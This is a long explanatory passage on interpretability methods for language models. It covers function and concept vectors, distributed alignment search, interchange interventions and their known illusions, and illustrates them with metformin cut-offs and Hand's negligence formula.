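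Function vectors are hard to read as words. Applying the unembedding matrix to GPT-J's antonym vector gives tokens such as "lesser", "negate" and "destroy". When Todd and colleagues built a new vector to match the original's top 100 tokens, it produced antonyms in only 4.8% of cases, compared with 48.2% for the original. A researcher using this method, known as the logit lens, could guess that the original vector involves reversal but would miss most of what makes it produce antonyms.

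### The heads that act and the heads that generalise

Switching from an open question to multiple choice changes a prompt more than rewording it does. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) compared open-ended and multiple-choice prompts in four models (Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and Qwen 2.5 7B and 72B). It tested seven relations, including antonym, cause and effect, and singular to plural, each in three formats: open-ended English, open-ended French or Spanish, and multiple choice.

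They ranked the heads in two ways. One was the average indirect effect. The other was representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. If $u_i$ is a head's output for prompt $i$, this method first computes the similarity of every pair of prompts:

$$S_{ik} = \cos(u_i, u_k).$$

A second table, $C$, has a 1 where two prompts share a relation and a 0 where they don't, whatever their formats. The head's score is the rank correlation between $S$ and $C$. The score is high if antonym prompts produce similar outputs whether they are in English, French or multiple-choice format, and plural prompts produce different outputs. Adding the outputs of the best-scoring heads gives a concept vector.

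The table shows how many heads the two rankings had in common.

| Model | Among the top 5 | Among the top 20 | Among the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 39 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 13 |

The longer lists overlap more than expected by chance, since two random sets of 100 heads in Llama 3.1 8B would share about 10. But the vectors in this study use at most five heads, and the two kinds share none at that size.

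Function vectors for the same relation had a cosine similarity close to zero between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from prompts with the same type of question had an average similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.55 for concept vectors. The format effect persisted when the multiple-choice prompts asked for a word instead of a letter, so it doesn't come only from the kind of answer.

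To compare how the vectors steer a model, Opiełka and colleagues wrote ambiguous prompts that mixed two relations, for example three antonym pairs with two English-French translation pairs. For the query "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave the first token of the French *salé* a probability of 49% and "sweet" 2%. The researchers then added antonym vectors from each of the three formats. The table shows the token whose probability rose most.

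| Where the antonym vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open-ended French | start of *sucré* (sweet), +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The bracket is the start of an answer like "(d)". This is a single chosen example, but the general pattern was similar. Function vectors usually had the larger effect when the formats matched, and concept vectors were more consistent when the formats differed.

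The function vector from multiple-choice prompts may still carry the relation. In a separate test on Llama 3.1 70B, the researchers patched head outputs from multiple-choice prompts into shuffled open-ended English ones. The best head raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 0.23, so it must have carried something about the relation. In the other direction, the best head raised it by only 0.02. The vector may contain both "antonym" and "write a bracket", and the second may have the stronger effect in the ambiguous prompt.

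It is less clear that models use the concept vector. Its heads didn't stand out in any of the patching tests, and adding the vector to a prompt without examples had almost no effect. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that these heads might recognise a relation that the function-vector heads then carry out, or that they might be a backup the model rarely uses. Neither idea has experimental support yet. The concept vector is therefore better evidence than the function vector that the model encodes a general relation, but weaker evidence of something that affects the answer.

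### Relations with no common vector

*Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025), by the same three researchers, reported an earlier version of these results for Llama 3.1. In that study, a concept vector could match the right relation even when the model's answer was wrong. The multiple-choice results were weaker, since antonym vectors of both kinds from multiple-choice prompts barely steered the model. The 2026 experiments tuned the number of heads and the strength of the vectors on antonym prompts in all three formats, which may explain part of the difference.

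The 2025 study also looked for concept vectors for "previous" and "next". Some prompts used familiar lists (Monday, Tuesday). Others used a row of random letters or words with a star in it, and the model had to give the item just before or after the star. No head scored above 0.16 for these two relations, whereas the best head for antonyms, categories and translations scored 0.75. Yet Llama 3.1 70B got 98% of the list questions and 62% of the star questions right, so it doesn't seem to need one general vector for "next" to answer them.

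The model also did badly when it had to apply "next" to an altered alphabet, with accuracy falling from 35% on the normal alphabet to 10% with two letters out of place and 0% with ten. The researchers link this to the missing vector, although the model was already wrong most of the time with the normal alphabet. They also note that their method would miss a nonlinear representation. Another explanation is that "the day after Monday" and "the letter after the star" are different tasks that happen to share an English word, since the first requires a memorised list and the second copying from the prompt.

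The failure may matter for laboratory cut-offs, because "below 30" is an ordering relation, like "previous". A model might correctly handle an eGFR below 30, a potassium level below 3.5 and an age below 18 without representing "below" the same way in each case.

### Rules for arbitrary tokens

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that function vectors can be abstract. The researchers gave the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 sequences of randomly chosen tokens that followed one of two rules, ABA or ABB. After "lamp river lamp, coin moss coin, salt drum", the ABA rule requires "salt". The model was right 95% of the time, and it can't have learned these sequences from text.

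For their main test, the researchers reversed the first two words of every group to get "river lamp lamp, moss coin coin, drum salt". This sequence follows ABB, but its answer is also "salt". They then patched a head's output from the second sequence into the first. If the head carried the answer, the model would still predict "salt". If it carried the rule, the model would apply ABB to "salt drum" and predict "drum".

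The results suggest three stages. Early heads mark each token by its role, A or B. Heads in the middle layers, called symbolic induction heads, predict the role that comes next. Later heads find the token that has this role. Silencing the highest-scoring heads of any one kind soon reduced the probability of the right answer to almost zero, while silencing low-scoring heads in the same layers had little effect until nearly all of them had been silenced.

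A head's score as a symbolic induction head correlated closely with its average indirect effect ($r = 0.82$), so the heads that make up function vectors can carry a rule that doesn't depend on particular words. Some correlation was likely anyway, because both scores measure the effect of patching a head at the last token, using the same two rules. The outputs also retained traces of the specific tokens. The main limitation is that every prompt had the same layout, so the study doesn't test whether the rule survives a change of format, which is where Opiełka and colleagues found the problem.

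### Vectors for a drug interaction or a legal test

No published work appears to have extracted a function vector from a medical or legal task. The nearest is *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026), which finds attention heads that distinguish grounded answers from ones that agree with a user's false claim, then steers the model towards grounded answers. Its vectors represent a way of responding rather than a medical relation.

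For the simvastatin example, a researcher could write prompts that list drugs with the enzymes they inhibit, without using the word "inhibits", which is an advantage over the linear map. As with linear maps, the list would need drugs that inhibit one enzyme but are broken down by another, because otherwise it would fit both relations. Todd and colleagues describe a function vector as a trigger for a procedure, so even a vector that made the model name inhibited enzymes needn't contain any pharmacology. Like a linear map, it also wouldn't show that the model uses the relation when it answers a question about a patient.

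Format is a serious problem for the legal standard of reasonable care because lawyers meet the same test in very different kinds of text. A statute states it in general terms, much like an instruction; a case tells a story and gives a verdict, much like an example; and an exam question offers four options. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extended Todd and colleagues' method to prompts other than examples. According to Opiełka and colleagues, it found that different ways of prompting produce different causal representations of a task.

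Suppose a researcher extracts a vector from short stories about barges and cars, each followed by "careless" or "careful", and adding it makes the model judge new stories correctly. The vector might represent reasonable care, or it might represent the instruction "give a one-word verdict on this story", which the model follows using its ordinary knowledge. To help tell which, the researcher can extract vectors for a second legal question in the same formats, such as whether a place counts as a dwelling. If the vector for care from stories is more similar to the vector for dwellings from stories than to the vector for care from statutes, it mostly carries the format. The researcher should also add each vector to prompts in the other two formats. A vector that works only on stories is weak evidence that the model has a general standard of care, but the model could still have one, because a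 concept vector might exist in other attention heads.

The verdict words "careless" and "careful" would reveal the task even after the answers were shuffled to hide it, so the heads' average indirect effects would be too small. Neutral labels such as "A" and "B" avoid this. They also allow a test from *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), which kept the task the same but changed which label stood for which answer. The unedited models followed the new labels, but the function vector's effect didn't reverse with them. That study covered only two models and four tasks about words. If the same happened with reasonable care, a vector that favored "A" when that label meant "careless" would still favor "A" when it meant "careful", so it would be promoting a label instead of carrying the standard.

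Many legal tests also have several parts. For example, a court may have to find a duty, a failure of care and resulting harm. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that function vectors have a limited scope when a task combines independent subtasks. Adding vectors together sometimes helps. Todd and colleagues combined three vectors to make GPT-J name the capital of the last country in a list. This worked in 60% of cases, compared with 15% for a vector extracted directly from that task. The same method gave the antonym of the last word in only 7% of cases. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (Fu, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) combined vectors for relations such as "above" and "left of" in Qwen3-VL, a model that also reads images. On new relations such as "above left", the model scored 45.1% with the combined vectors, compared with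 28.7% when it saw four examples instead.

"Above left" is a fair analogy for a legal test that requires both a duty and a failure of care, since each part can hold separately. It fits Hand's formula poorly, because the formula multiplies likelihood by damage rather than adding them. Adding a vector for likelihood to one for damage might make the model take account of both, but success wouldn't show that it had weighed one against the other.

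## How can a threshold or balancing test be tested as a hidden variable?

To test whether a model weighs the likelihood of an accident against the cost of preventing it, a researcher first has to specify what weighing would involve. In causal abstraction, the researcher does this by writing the suspected reasoning as a causal model, a small program whose variables affect one another in a stated way. They then change a variable in the program, make what should be the same change inside the network, and compare the two answers. The program is a causal abstraction of the network if the answers keep matching under such changes.

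A variable in the program is defined by what it depends on and what it affects. For example, "below the cut-off" depends on the patient's eGFR and the drug's cut-off, and it determines the advice. The method can test for this variable even if no word in the model's vocabulary expresses it, so it suits thresholds and standards better than any readout that has to produce a word.

### Swapping a variable

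For the metformin example, the program could be

$$V = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x < c \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \text{answer} = \begin{cases} \text{stop} & \text{if } V = 1 \\ \text{continue} & \text{if } V = 0 \end{cases}$$

where $x$ is the patient's eGFR, $c$ is the cut-off (30 for metformin) and $V$ is the hidden variable.

The researcher chooses two inputs, a base and a source. Suppose the base patient has an eGFR of 45 and the source patient has one of 22. The program gives $V = 0$ for the base and answers "continue". If the researcher runs it on the base again but sets $V$ to 1, its value for the source, the answer becomes "stop". To test the network in the same way, they run it on the source prompt and save the part of the activation that supposedly holds $V$. They then run it on the base prompt, replace the same part with the saved one, and let the network finish.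 If the hypothesis is right, the network should now answer "stop". If the source patient's eGFR is 80 instead, $V$ is 0 for both patients, so the answer should still be "continue".

This swap is an interchange intervention. It is a form of activation patching, but it usually replaces only part of an activation, and the program predicts a specific answer for every pair of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of correct predictions:

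$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D} \mathbb{1}\big[N_{V \leftarrow s}(b) = A_{V \leftarrow s}(b)\big].$$

Here $D$ is the set of base and source pairs, $N_{V \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's answer to base $b$ after the swap from source $s$, and $A_{V \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the program's answer to $b$ after the same swap.

The choice of pairs strongly affects the score. If the answer should stay the same in 80% of the pairs, a swap that does nothing scores 80%, provided the network answers the base prompts correctly. A fair test needs about as many pairs where the answer should change as where it shouldn't.

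### Finding the part that holds the variable

The researcher also has to know which part of the activation to swap. Early work assigned each variable its own group of coordinates. Using a network with only two hidden values, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, showed how this can go wrong. The network decides whether two statements $p$ and $q$ are both true, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

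$$h_1 = 0.94p - 0.34q, \qquad h_2 = 0.34p + 0.94q, \qquad \text{answer "true" if } h_1 + h_2 > 1.8.$$

The network is right for all four inputs. Suppose that only $q$ is true in the base, while both statements are true in the source. Importing $p$ from the source should change the answer to "true". Replacing $h_1$ gives $0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54$, which is below 1.8, so the network still answers "false". This test misses the variable for $p$ because it is spread over both $h_1$ and $h_2$. Rotating the pair $(h_1, h_2)$ by 20 degrees gives new coordinates that are exactly $p$ and $q$. Swapping the first of these raises the sum to 1.88, and the answer changes as predicted.

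Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns such a rotation. In the compact form that *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses, the researcher looks for $k$ perpendicular directions in the activation, which form the columns of a matrix $Q$. If $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the activations for the base and the source, the swap produces

$$h' = h_b + QQ^{\top}(h_s - h_b).$$

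This replaces the part of the activation that lies along the $k$ directions and leaves the rest unchanged. Training adjusts $Q$ until the network's answers after the swap match the program's predictions as closely as possible. The network's weights don't change. The researcher then measures IIA on pairs not used in training.

Unlike a linear probe, which learns its direction from labels, DAS learns from the effect of a swap on the answer.

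### The truth value or the number?

Suppose that swapping in the part from the patient at 22 changes the advice for the patient at 45. The swapped part might hold "below the cut-off" or just the number 22, which the network then compares with 30 in a later layer, and either would lead to the advice "stop".

An invented drug with a different cut-off separates them. In the table below, the base patient always has an eGFR of 45.

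| Drug in the base | Source | Answer if the swap imports the number | Answer if it imports "below the cut-off" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metformin, cut-off 30 | Metformin, eGFR 22 | Stop | Stop |
| Metformin, cut-off 30 | Metformin, eGFR 80 | Continue | Continue |
| Invented drug, cut-off 15 | Metformin, eGFR 22 | Continue | Stop |
| Metformin, cut-off 30 | Invented drug, eGFR 22 | Stop | Continue |

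In the third row, the number 22 is above the invented drug's cut-off, so importing it would leave the advice unchanged, whereas importing "below the cut-off" would change it. The fourth row is a useful check because it reverses these predictions. Without it, a swap that had no effect would look like evidence that the number had been imported.

The prompt has to state the invented drug's cut-off, so it should also state metformin's, or the prompts will differ in more than the numbers. This design tests only whether the network applies a cut-off given in the prompt. To test whether it treats a cut-off learned in training the same way, the researcher could apply the learned directions, without retraining them, to prompts that name metformin but don't mention 30. A base patient with an eGFR of 70 would be safer for that test, because the FDA advises reassessing treatment when eGFR falls below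 45.

Geiger and colleagues found a case where this distinction mattered. They trained a language model to judge whether one sentence implied another when the two differed by a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". A program with one variable for whether the first word implies the second reached an IIA of 100%. But the part of the activation they had found could be split into the identities of the two words, so it stored the words to be compared rather than the result of the comparison. They trained another network to judge whether two pairs of items had the same relation, equal or unequal. They couldn't split its variables in this way, which indicated that the network had computed the relation itself.

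The test using the invented drug can't distinguish between all the alternatives. The activation might hold the distance from the cut-off, $x - c$, which is $-8$ for the patient at 22 on metformin, and importing $-8$ would also change the advice for the invented drug. To detect a stored distance, the researcher needs a question whose answer depends on it, such as one about a rule that halves the dose just below the cut-off and stops the drug further down.

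### Alpaca and the price bracket

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) ran a threshold test on Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter instruction-following model. The prompt told Alpaca to say yes only if an item cost between two amounts, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and then gave a price. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. The researchers compared four programs, using a version of DAS that also learns how many directions a variable needs.

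| Program | Hidden variable | IIA with a random rotation | Best IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the price is above the lower bound | about 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Left and right boundary | Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper one | about 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Mid-point distance | The middle of the bracket | about 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Bracket identity | The two bounds, stored together | about 0.60 | 0.72 |

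All four programs answer every ordinary question correctly, so Alpaca's accuracy can't distinguish them. Their predictions differ only after a swap. Suppose the bracket is $3 to $8, the base price is $2 and the source price is $9. The right answer is "no" in both cases. But if the researcher copies the result "above the lower bound" from the source, a program that checks the lower bound separately combines it with the base's "below the upper bound" and answers "yes". Copying the source's price or final answer instead would give "no". If the network answers "yes" after this swap, that is hard to explain unless it also checks the lower bound separately.

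The boundary programs clearly did better, both in absolute terms and relative to a random rotation. The low scores of the other two are less conclusive because the researchers searched only from the first digit of the price onwards. They could have missed a representation of the bracket at the earlier words that state it.

The learned directions also worked in new settings. Wu and colleagues trained them for the left-boundary program on a bracket of $5.49 to $8.49, where the best IIA was 0.94, and applied them unchanged to a bracket of $2.51 to $5.51, where it was 0.95. So the variable isn't tied to particular prices, although a variable for the distance from the bound could transfer just as well. For the program with both boundaries, the best IIA was 0.83 both when the researchers added irrelevant text to the prompt and when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No".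 With the new answer words, the directions failed mainly in the last layers at the final token, where the model's activations were already tied to the answer words.

These checks matter because DAS can find structure by chance. In an untrained network that couldn't do the task, it reached an IIA of up to 69%, close to the 66% from always giving the most common answer. Its IIA fell to zero in the new settings. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports that even a trained network can pass the test through a spurious pathway.

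On 1,000 prompts that Alpaca answered wrongly, the best IIA for the two-boundary program was still 0.71. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model used the same mechanism there and narrowly missed the right answer. If the same happens in medicine, a model could give wrong advice about metformin even though it compares the eGFR with the cut-off.

The prompt in Alpaca's task states both bounds, which makes the task simpler than the metformin question in one important way. A model asked about metformin may have to recall the cut-off before comparing anything with it.

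### A threshold that DAS could hardly find

Carrying the one in addition is also a threshold, because the carry is 1 if the last digits add up to at least ten and 0 if they don't. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested for this variable in two open models as part of *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. Their example takes $17 + 25$ as the base and $30 + 47$ as the source. The base carries a one and the source doesn't, so replacing the base's carry with the source's should change the answer from 42 to 32.

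The results were poor. In Llama 3.1 8B, DAS averaged an IIA of 54% across layers and reached 65% at the best one. In Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 31% and 35%, which Mueller and colleagues regard as chance. They used only sums that the models got right, so wrong answers to the original sums can't explain the failure. The models may add numbers without a carry variable, or they may represent the carry in a form that a rotation can't isolate. A familiar method that always gives the right answer, such as the carrying children learn at school, can therefore fail to describe what a network does.

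Llama reads a two-digit number as a single token, whereas Gemma reads it digit by digit. Mueller and colleagues think this probably explains the difference between the models. It could also affect laboratory values, since a model may read an eGFR of 28 as "28" or as "2" and "8".

DAS was much more successful with multiple-choice science questions. The program first works out the position of the right option and then looks up its letter. Suppose the right option is third in the base, where the letters are A to D, and first in the source, where they are P to S. Importing the position from the source should give "A", while importing the letter should give "P". In the best layers, IIA for the position was 88% in Gemma and 84% in Llama.

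The metformin test needs a similar contrast, because "below the cut-off" and "stop" always go together in the examples so far. The source question could be "Should the patient stop taking it?" and the base question "Can the patient continue?" Importing "below the cut-off" should then change the base answer from "yes" to "no", while importing the source's answer would leave it at "yes".

DAS had the best results overall in the benchmark. Choosing among sparse autoencoder features worked no better than choosing among the activation's original coordinates. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods using nonlinear functions did substantially better in a later competition based on the same benchmark. Such methods might help with variables like the carry. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that a sufficiently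 flexible map can match almost any network to any program, so a match found with a more flexible map is weaker evidence that the network computes the variable.

### What a middling score can mean

An IIA of 78% is hard to interpret because the variable might be slightly wrong for every input, or right for some inputs and wrong for others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, offer a way to distinguish these cases. They trained a small GPT-2 model to evaluate statements of the form "(A and B) or C". At one layer, well before the final output, a variable for the whole statement's truth value had an IIA of about 78%.

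They linked two inputs whenever swaps in both directions gave the predicted answers, then looked for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs were linked. In one such group, "A and B" was almost always false. When "A and B" is false, the whole statement is true exactly when C is true, so a direction that encodes only C can be mistaken for one that encodes the final answer. Swaps between this group and inputs where "A and B" was true failed, which suggested that "A and B" was a missing variable. Repeating the procedure recovered the remaining steps.

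For metformin, the same procedure might show that swaps of "below 30" work for patients well below 30 or above 45, but fail for those in between. The advice for those patients depends partly on whether they already take the drug, so the researcher would add that as another variable. Without the breakdown, the researcher might discard a program that is right for most patients.

A variable that passes these tests can also help predict a model's mistakes. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted whether a model's answer was correct, either by checking whether its causal variables took the values they should or by basing the prediction on those values. On unfamiliar kinds of input, both approaches worked better than methods that ignored the causal role of the model's internal features. A hospital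 might similarly check the variable for "below the cut-off" when a patient's notes differ from those used in testing.

### Likelihood, damage and cost

Under Hand's test, an owner is negligent if the burden of precautions is less than the probability of an accident times the damage ($B < PL$). A network that follows this test should have one hidden variable for the product $PL$ and another for whether the owner is negligent.

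In the base case, $B = 10$, $P = 0.1$ and $L = 2{,}000$, so the product $PL$ is 200. This exceeds $B$, so the owner was negligent. In the source case, $B = 100$, $P = 0.01$ and $L = 2{,}000$, so $PL$ is 20, which is less than $B$, and the owner wasn't negligent. If the researcher imports the product from the source, the program compares the base case's burden of 10 with 20 and still finds the base owner negligent. Importing the source's conclusion instead changes the verdict to not negligent.

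An unchanged verdict could also mean that the swap had no effect, so testing the product requires a source case whose product would change the verdict. A source with $B = 1$, $P = 0.05$ and $L = 120$ works. Its product is 6, so the source owner was negligent as well, but putting 6 into the base case makes precautions cost more than the expected loss. The table shows the program's verdict on the base case after each swap.

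| Imported variable | From $B = 100$, $P = 0.01$, $L = 2{,}000$ | From $B = 1$, $P = 0.05$, $L = 120$ |
|---|---|---|
| Probability $P$ | Negligent ($10 < 20$) | Negligent ($10 < 100$) |
| Damage $L$ | Negligent ($10 < 200$) | Negligent ($10 < 12$) |
| Burden $B$ | Negligent ($100 < 200$) | Negligent ($1 < 200$) |
| Product $PL$ | Negligent ($10 < 20$) | Not negligent ($10 > 6$) |
| Conclusion | Not negligent | Negligent |

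With the second source, only the product changes the verdict. Neither the base nor the source would produce "not negligent" by itself, so copying an answer can't explain the change.

A network might combine the three factors in a different order from Hand, though. In logarithms, his test adds $\log P$, $\log L$ and $-\log B$, which can be added in any order. A network could first compare the damage with the burden and then include the probability. It would reach the same verdicts as Hand without having a variable for $PL$.

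Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, found a grouping that a textbook wouldn't suggest. They asked models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" If $r$ stands for the number and $s$ for the size of the unit, the first quantity is larger when

$$\log r_1 + \log s_1 - \log r_2 - \log s_2 > 0.$$

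A person would probably convert both quantities to the same unit, which means computing $\log r_1 + \log s_1$ and $\log r_2 + \log s_2$ and comparing the two. Another program compares the numbers with each other and the units with each other, and then adds the differences:

$$(\log r_1 - \log r_2) + (\log s_1 - \log s_2).$$

The program that uses differences and the program that converts units both always give the right answer. Using distributed alignment search (DAS), the researchers imported the difference in numbers from one source input and the difference in units from another, with half the swaps meant to change the answer. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the program that uses differences reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 0.88 to 0.96 at four layers between the 8th and the 20th. The program that converts units scored above chance but lower than the other program at every layer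 reported. The program that uses differences also scored higher at most layers in the other five models tested this way.

The models also made systematic mistakes. Accuracy fell sharply when the two quantities were nearly equal, such as 110 cm and 1.2 m. For such close pairs in Qwen3-4B-Base, the exact difference between the quantities explained only 2% of the variation in the model's preference. Two crude cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 76%. These cues conflict for 110 cm and 1.2 m, because 110 is larger than 1.2 but a centimetre is smaller than a metre.

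Sasaki and colleagues conclude that the models rely on a collection of rough cues. Their evidence comes mainly from the statistical analysis. The program they tested with DAS adds the exact differences, so its high IIA supports the grouping but doesn't show that the model uses only rough cues. They acknowledge that their methods don't identify a single mechanism.

A test of Hand's formula should therefore include other groupings, even ones no lawyer would propose, such as the ratio $P/B$. The source with $B = 100$, $P = 0.01$ and $L = 2{,}000$ can't distinguish this ratio from the conclusion, because the damage is the same as in the base and importing either one flips the verdict. To distinguish them, the test can use a source with $B = 100$, $P = 0.1$ and $L = 500$. That owner wasn't negligent, so importing the conclusion flips the verdict. Importing the ratio of 0.001 instead gives $0.001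 \times 2{,}000 = 2$, which is above 1, so the base owner is still negligent.

The test should also include close cases where the factors conflict, such as an unlikely accident that would do enormous damage. A model that only registers "unlikely" and "enormous" might do well on easy cases but fail on these.

### Why reasonable care is harder

Wu and colleagues could write four programs for the price bracket because everybody agrees on what counts as a right answer, whereas lawyers disagree about how to combine the factors in reasonable care. A program could use Hand's formula or a weighted sum of the facts, but the Restatement's list of factors doesn't determine what answer the model should give after a swap. Researchers can test only the programs they think of, as Wu and colleagues point out, so a low IIA for Hand's formula wouldn't show that the model lacks a structured way of judging care.

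The factors also rarely come with numbers. A story about a barge might mention a storm warning and crowded moorings, but not a probability of 0.1. A researcher could sort each factor into low, medium and high, which gives $3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27$ combinations, and assign a verdict to each. Some verdicts are easy. If precautions cost little and serious damage is likely, for example, leaving the barge unattended is careless. But experts would disagree about many of the combinations in the middle.

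A researcher could avoid this disagreement by using the model's own verdicts, since the test is meant to show how the network reaches its answers, not whether they are good law. Wu and colleagues note that IIA can reach 100% even for a model that makes mistakes, provided the program explains the mistakes too. The researcher could ask the model about several stories for each combination, fill in the table of 27 with its usual verdicts, and then swap factors between new stories. The table fits the model's ordinary answers by design, so only the swaps would test whether the network has separate variables for likelihood, severity and burden.

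It would still be hard to decide what a swap should import. Each factor is a separate number in the numerical example, but one fact in a story can affect several factors. A storm makes the barge more likely to break loose, but it also makes staying aboard more dangerous for the bargee, which raises the burden. If a researcher imports the likelihood from a stormy night into a calm one and the verdict doesn't change, the reason may be that the swap also imported the higher burden.

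A researcher could learn the directions for "precautions cost less than the expected loss" from the numerical cases and then apply them, unchanged, to stories without numbers. The two kinds of prompt should use different words for the verdict, so that the swap can't just copy an answer. If swapping in the variable from a numerical case changes the verdict on a story as predicted, that is evidence that the model uses the same variable in both. If it doesn't, the model may compute verdicts on stories in some other way, or it may hold the variable at a different position.

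## What can a passed interchange test leave unproved?

High interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) shows that a researcher can control the answer by swapping part of an activation, but not that the network uses that part in the same way when nobody intervenes. For example, swapping the part matched to "reasonable care" could change verdicts as expected, but through a connection that is inactive in ordinary use. The alignment map could also have performed the computation itself, or combined two directions that are unrelated in the network.

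### Dormant pathways

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2023) describes how an idle connection can mislead researchers when a patch replaces only some directions of an activation, as in distributed alignment search (DAS).

Suppose two coordinates of an activation are $(a, d)$. The first is 1 if the patient's eGFR is below the cut-off and $-1$ otherwise, but no later layer reads it. The second is 0 for every ordinary input, although the advice would switch to "stop" if it rose to 1. The network gets its actual advice from somewhere else. Swapping $a$ does nothing because later layers ignore it, and swapping $d$ does nothing because it is always 0. But DAS can choose the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. With a base patient at $(-1, 0)$ and a source patient at $(1, 0)$, the swap gives

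$$(-1, 0) + \big(v \cdot (2, 0)\big)\,v = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).$$

The difference in $a$ has moved $d$ to 1, and the advice changes to "stop". The researcher would conclude that this layer holds the comparison the network uses, but the swap has only activated a dormant pathway. Makelov and colleagues show that the same illusion can occur when the patch replaces several directions at once.

They consider such a patch unfaithful because it relies on the model's null space, the directions in which a change has no effect on the output. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that using the null space need not be a fault, because a genuine representation may lie partly inside it. They also argued that whether something counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality. Atticus Geiger, who helped to develop DAS, is an author of both papers.

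The small network from the previous section, which decides whether $p$ and $q$ are both true, illustrates the reply. It answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2 > 1.8$, so raising $h_1$ and lowering $h_2$ by the same amount has no effect. When $p$ changes from false to true, the activation moves by

$$(0.94,\ 0.34) = (0.64,\ 0.64) + (0.30,\ {-0.30}).$$

The second part lies in the null space, yet the direction for $p$ is perfectly genuine.

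The two examples differ in whether the useful part varies by itself. In the network for $p$ and $q$, swapping only the first part, $(0.64, 0.64)$, still changes the answer. In the metformin example, the useful part is $d$, which is the same for both patients, so swapping it alone has no effect. A researcher could therefore remove the null-space part of a learned direction and repeat the test. This is harder in a language model, where many layers follow the swap and together determine which directions matter.

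### Maps that do the reasoning

DAS normally restricts the alignment map to a rotation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues asked what happens without any such restriction. They proved that any program for a task then matches any network, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
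3. At every layer, some activation would lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and coordinates to hold the program's variables in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption matters most for understanding the proof. If every input produces unique activations, an unrestricted map can in effect identify the input, run the program and store the result in a separate coordinate. After a swap, the map can translate the result back into an activation that makes the network give the predicted answer. The match is then no evidence of how the network reasons, because the map itself ran the program.

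The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second holds almost surely for a transformer with random weights, if the numbers have unlimited precision. The third can fail in theory, although language models seem able to produce every output in practice. But the theorem only guarantees that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could find it from a limited number of examples.

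To see whether training finds such maps, the researchers first used a small network for Geiger and colleagues' equality task, which compares two pairs of items. They compared maps restricted to the original coordinates, linear maps (rotations and reflections) and flexible non-linear maps. The maps restricted to the original coordinates generally did worst.

The next experiment used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The program's hidden variable is whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Only the two largest models learned this task.

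| Network and test | Linear map | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|
| Trained equality network, a variable for each pair | IIA falls substantially in the third layer | Near 100% in all three layers |
| Untrained equality network, same variables | Lower, and rises as the network trains | Over 80% |
| Trained Pythia 410M | Close to 100% | Near 100% |
| Untrained Pythia 410M | Lower, and roughly follows the model's accuracy as it trains | Near 100% |
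| Trained Pythia 410M, names not used to train the map | Fairly high | 100% |
| Untrained Pythia 410M, names not used to train the map | No match found | No match found |

An untrained network has random weights and can't do either task, so its high scores must come from the non-linear map. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes a network that solves the task. The map could also match the program, though less accurately, to the two small Pythia models that had finished training without learning the task.

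In the last row, the map for the untrained model failed on new names, apparently because it had learned something about particular ones. Even a flexible map can also fail because it lacks capacity. In the equality network, a program that stores the first item scored about 50% with every kind of map. The non-linear map exceeded 99% on its training data when the researchers trained it on only 1,000 examples, but it couldn't exceed 55% when they used 1.28 million. A high or low score can therefore reflect the map's capacity.

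### Two programs with the same verdicts

Another experiment resembles a problem lawyers face, where the same rule can have more than one structure. Suppose an owner is liable for harm if he was careless or broke a safety rule. One program first computes "careless and caused harm" and "broke a rule and caused harm", then checks whether either is true. Another first computes "careless or broke a rule", then checks whether there was harm. The two programs always give the same verdict but have different hidden variables.

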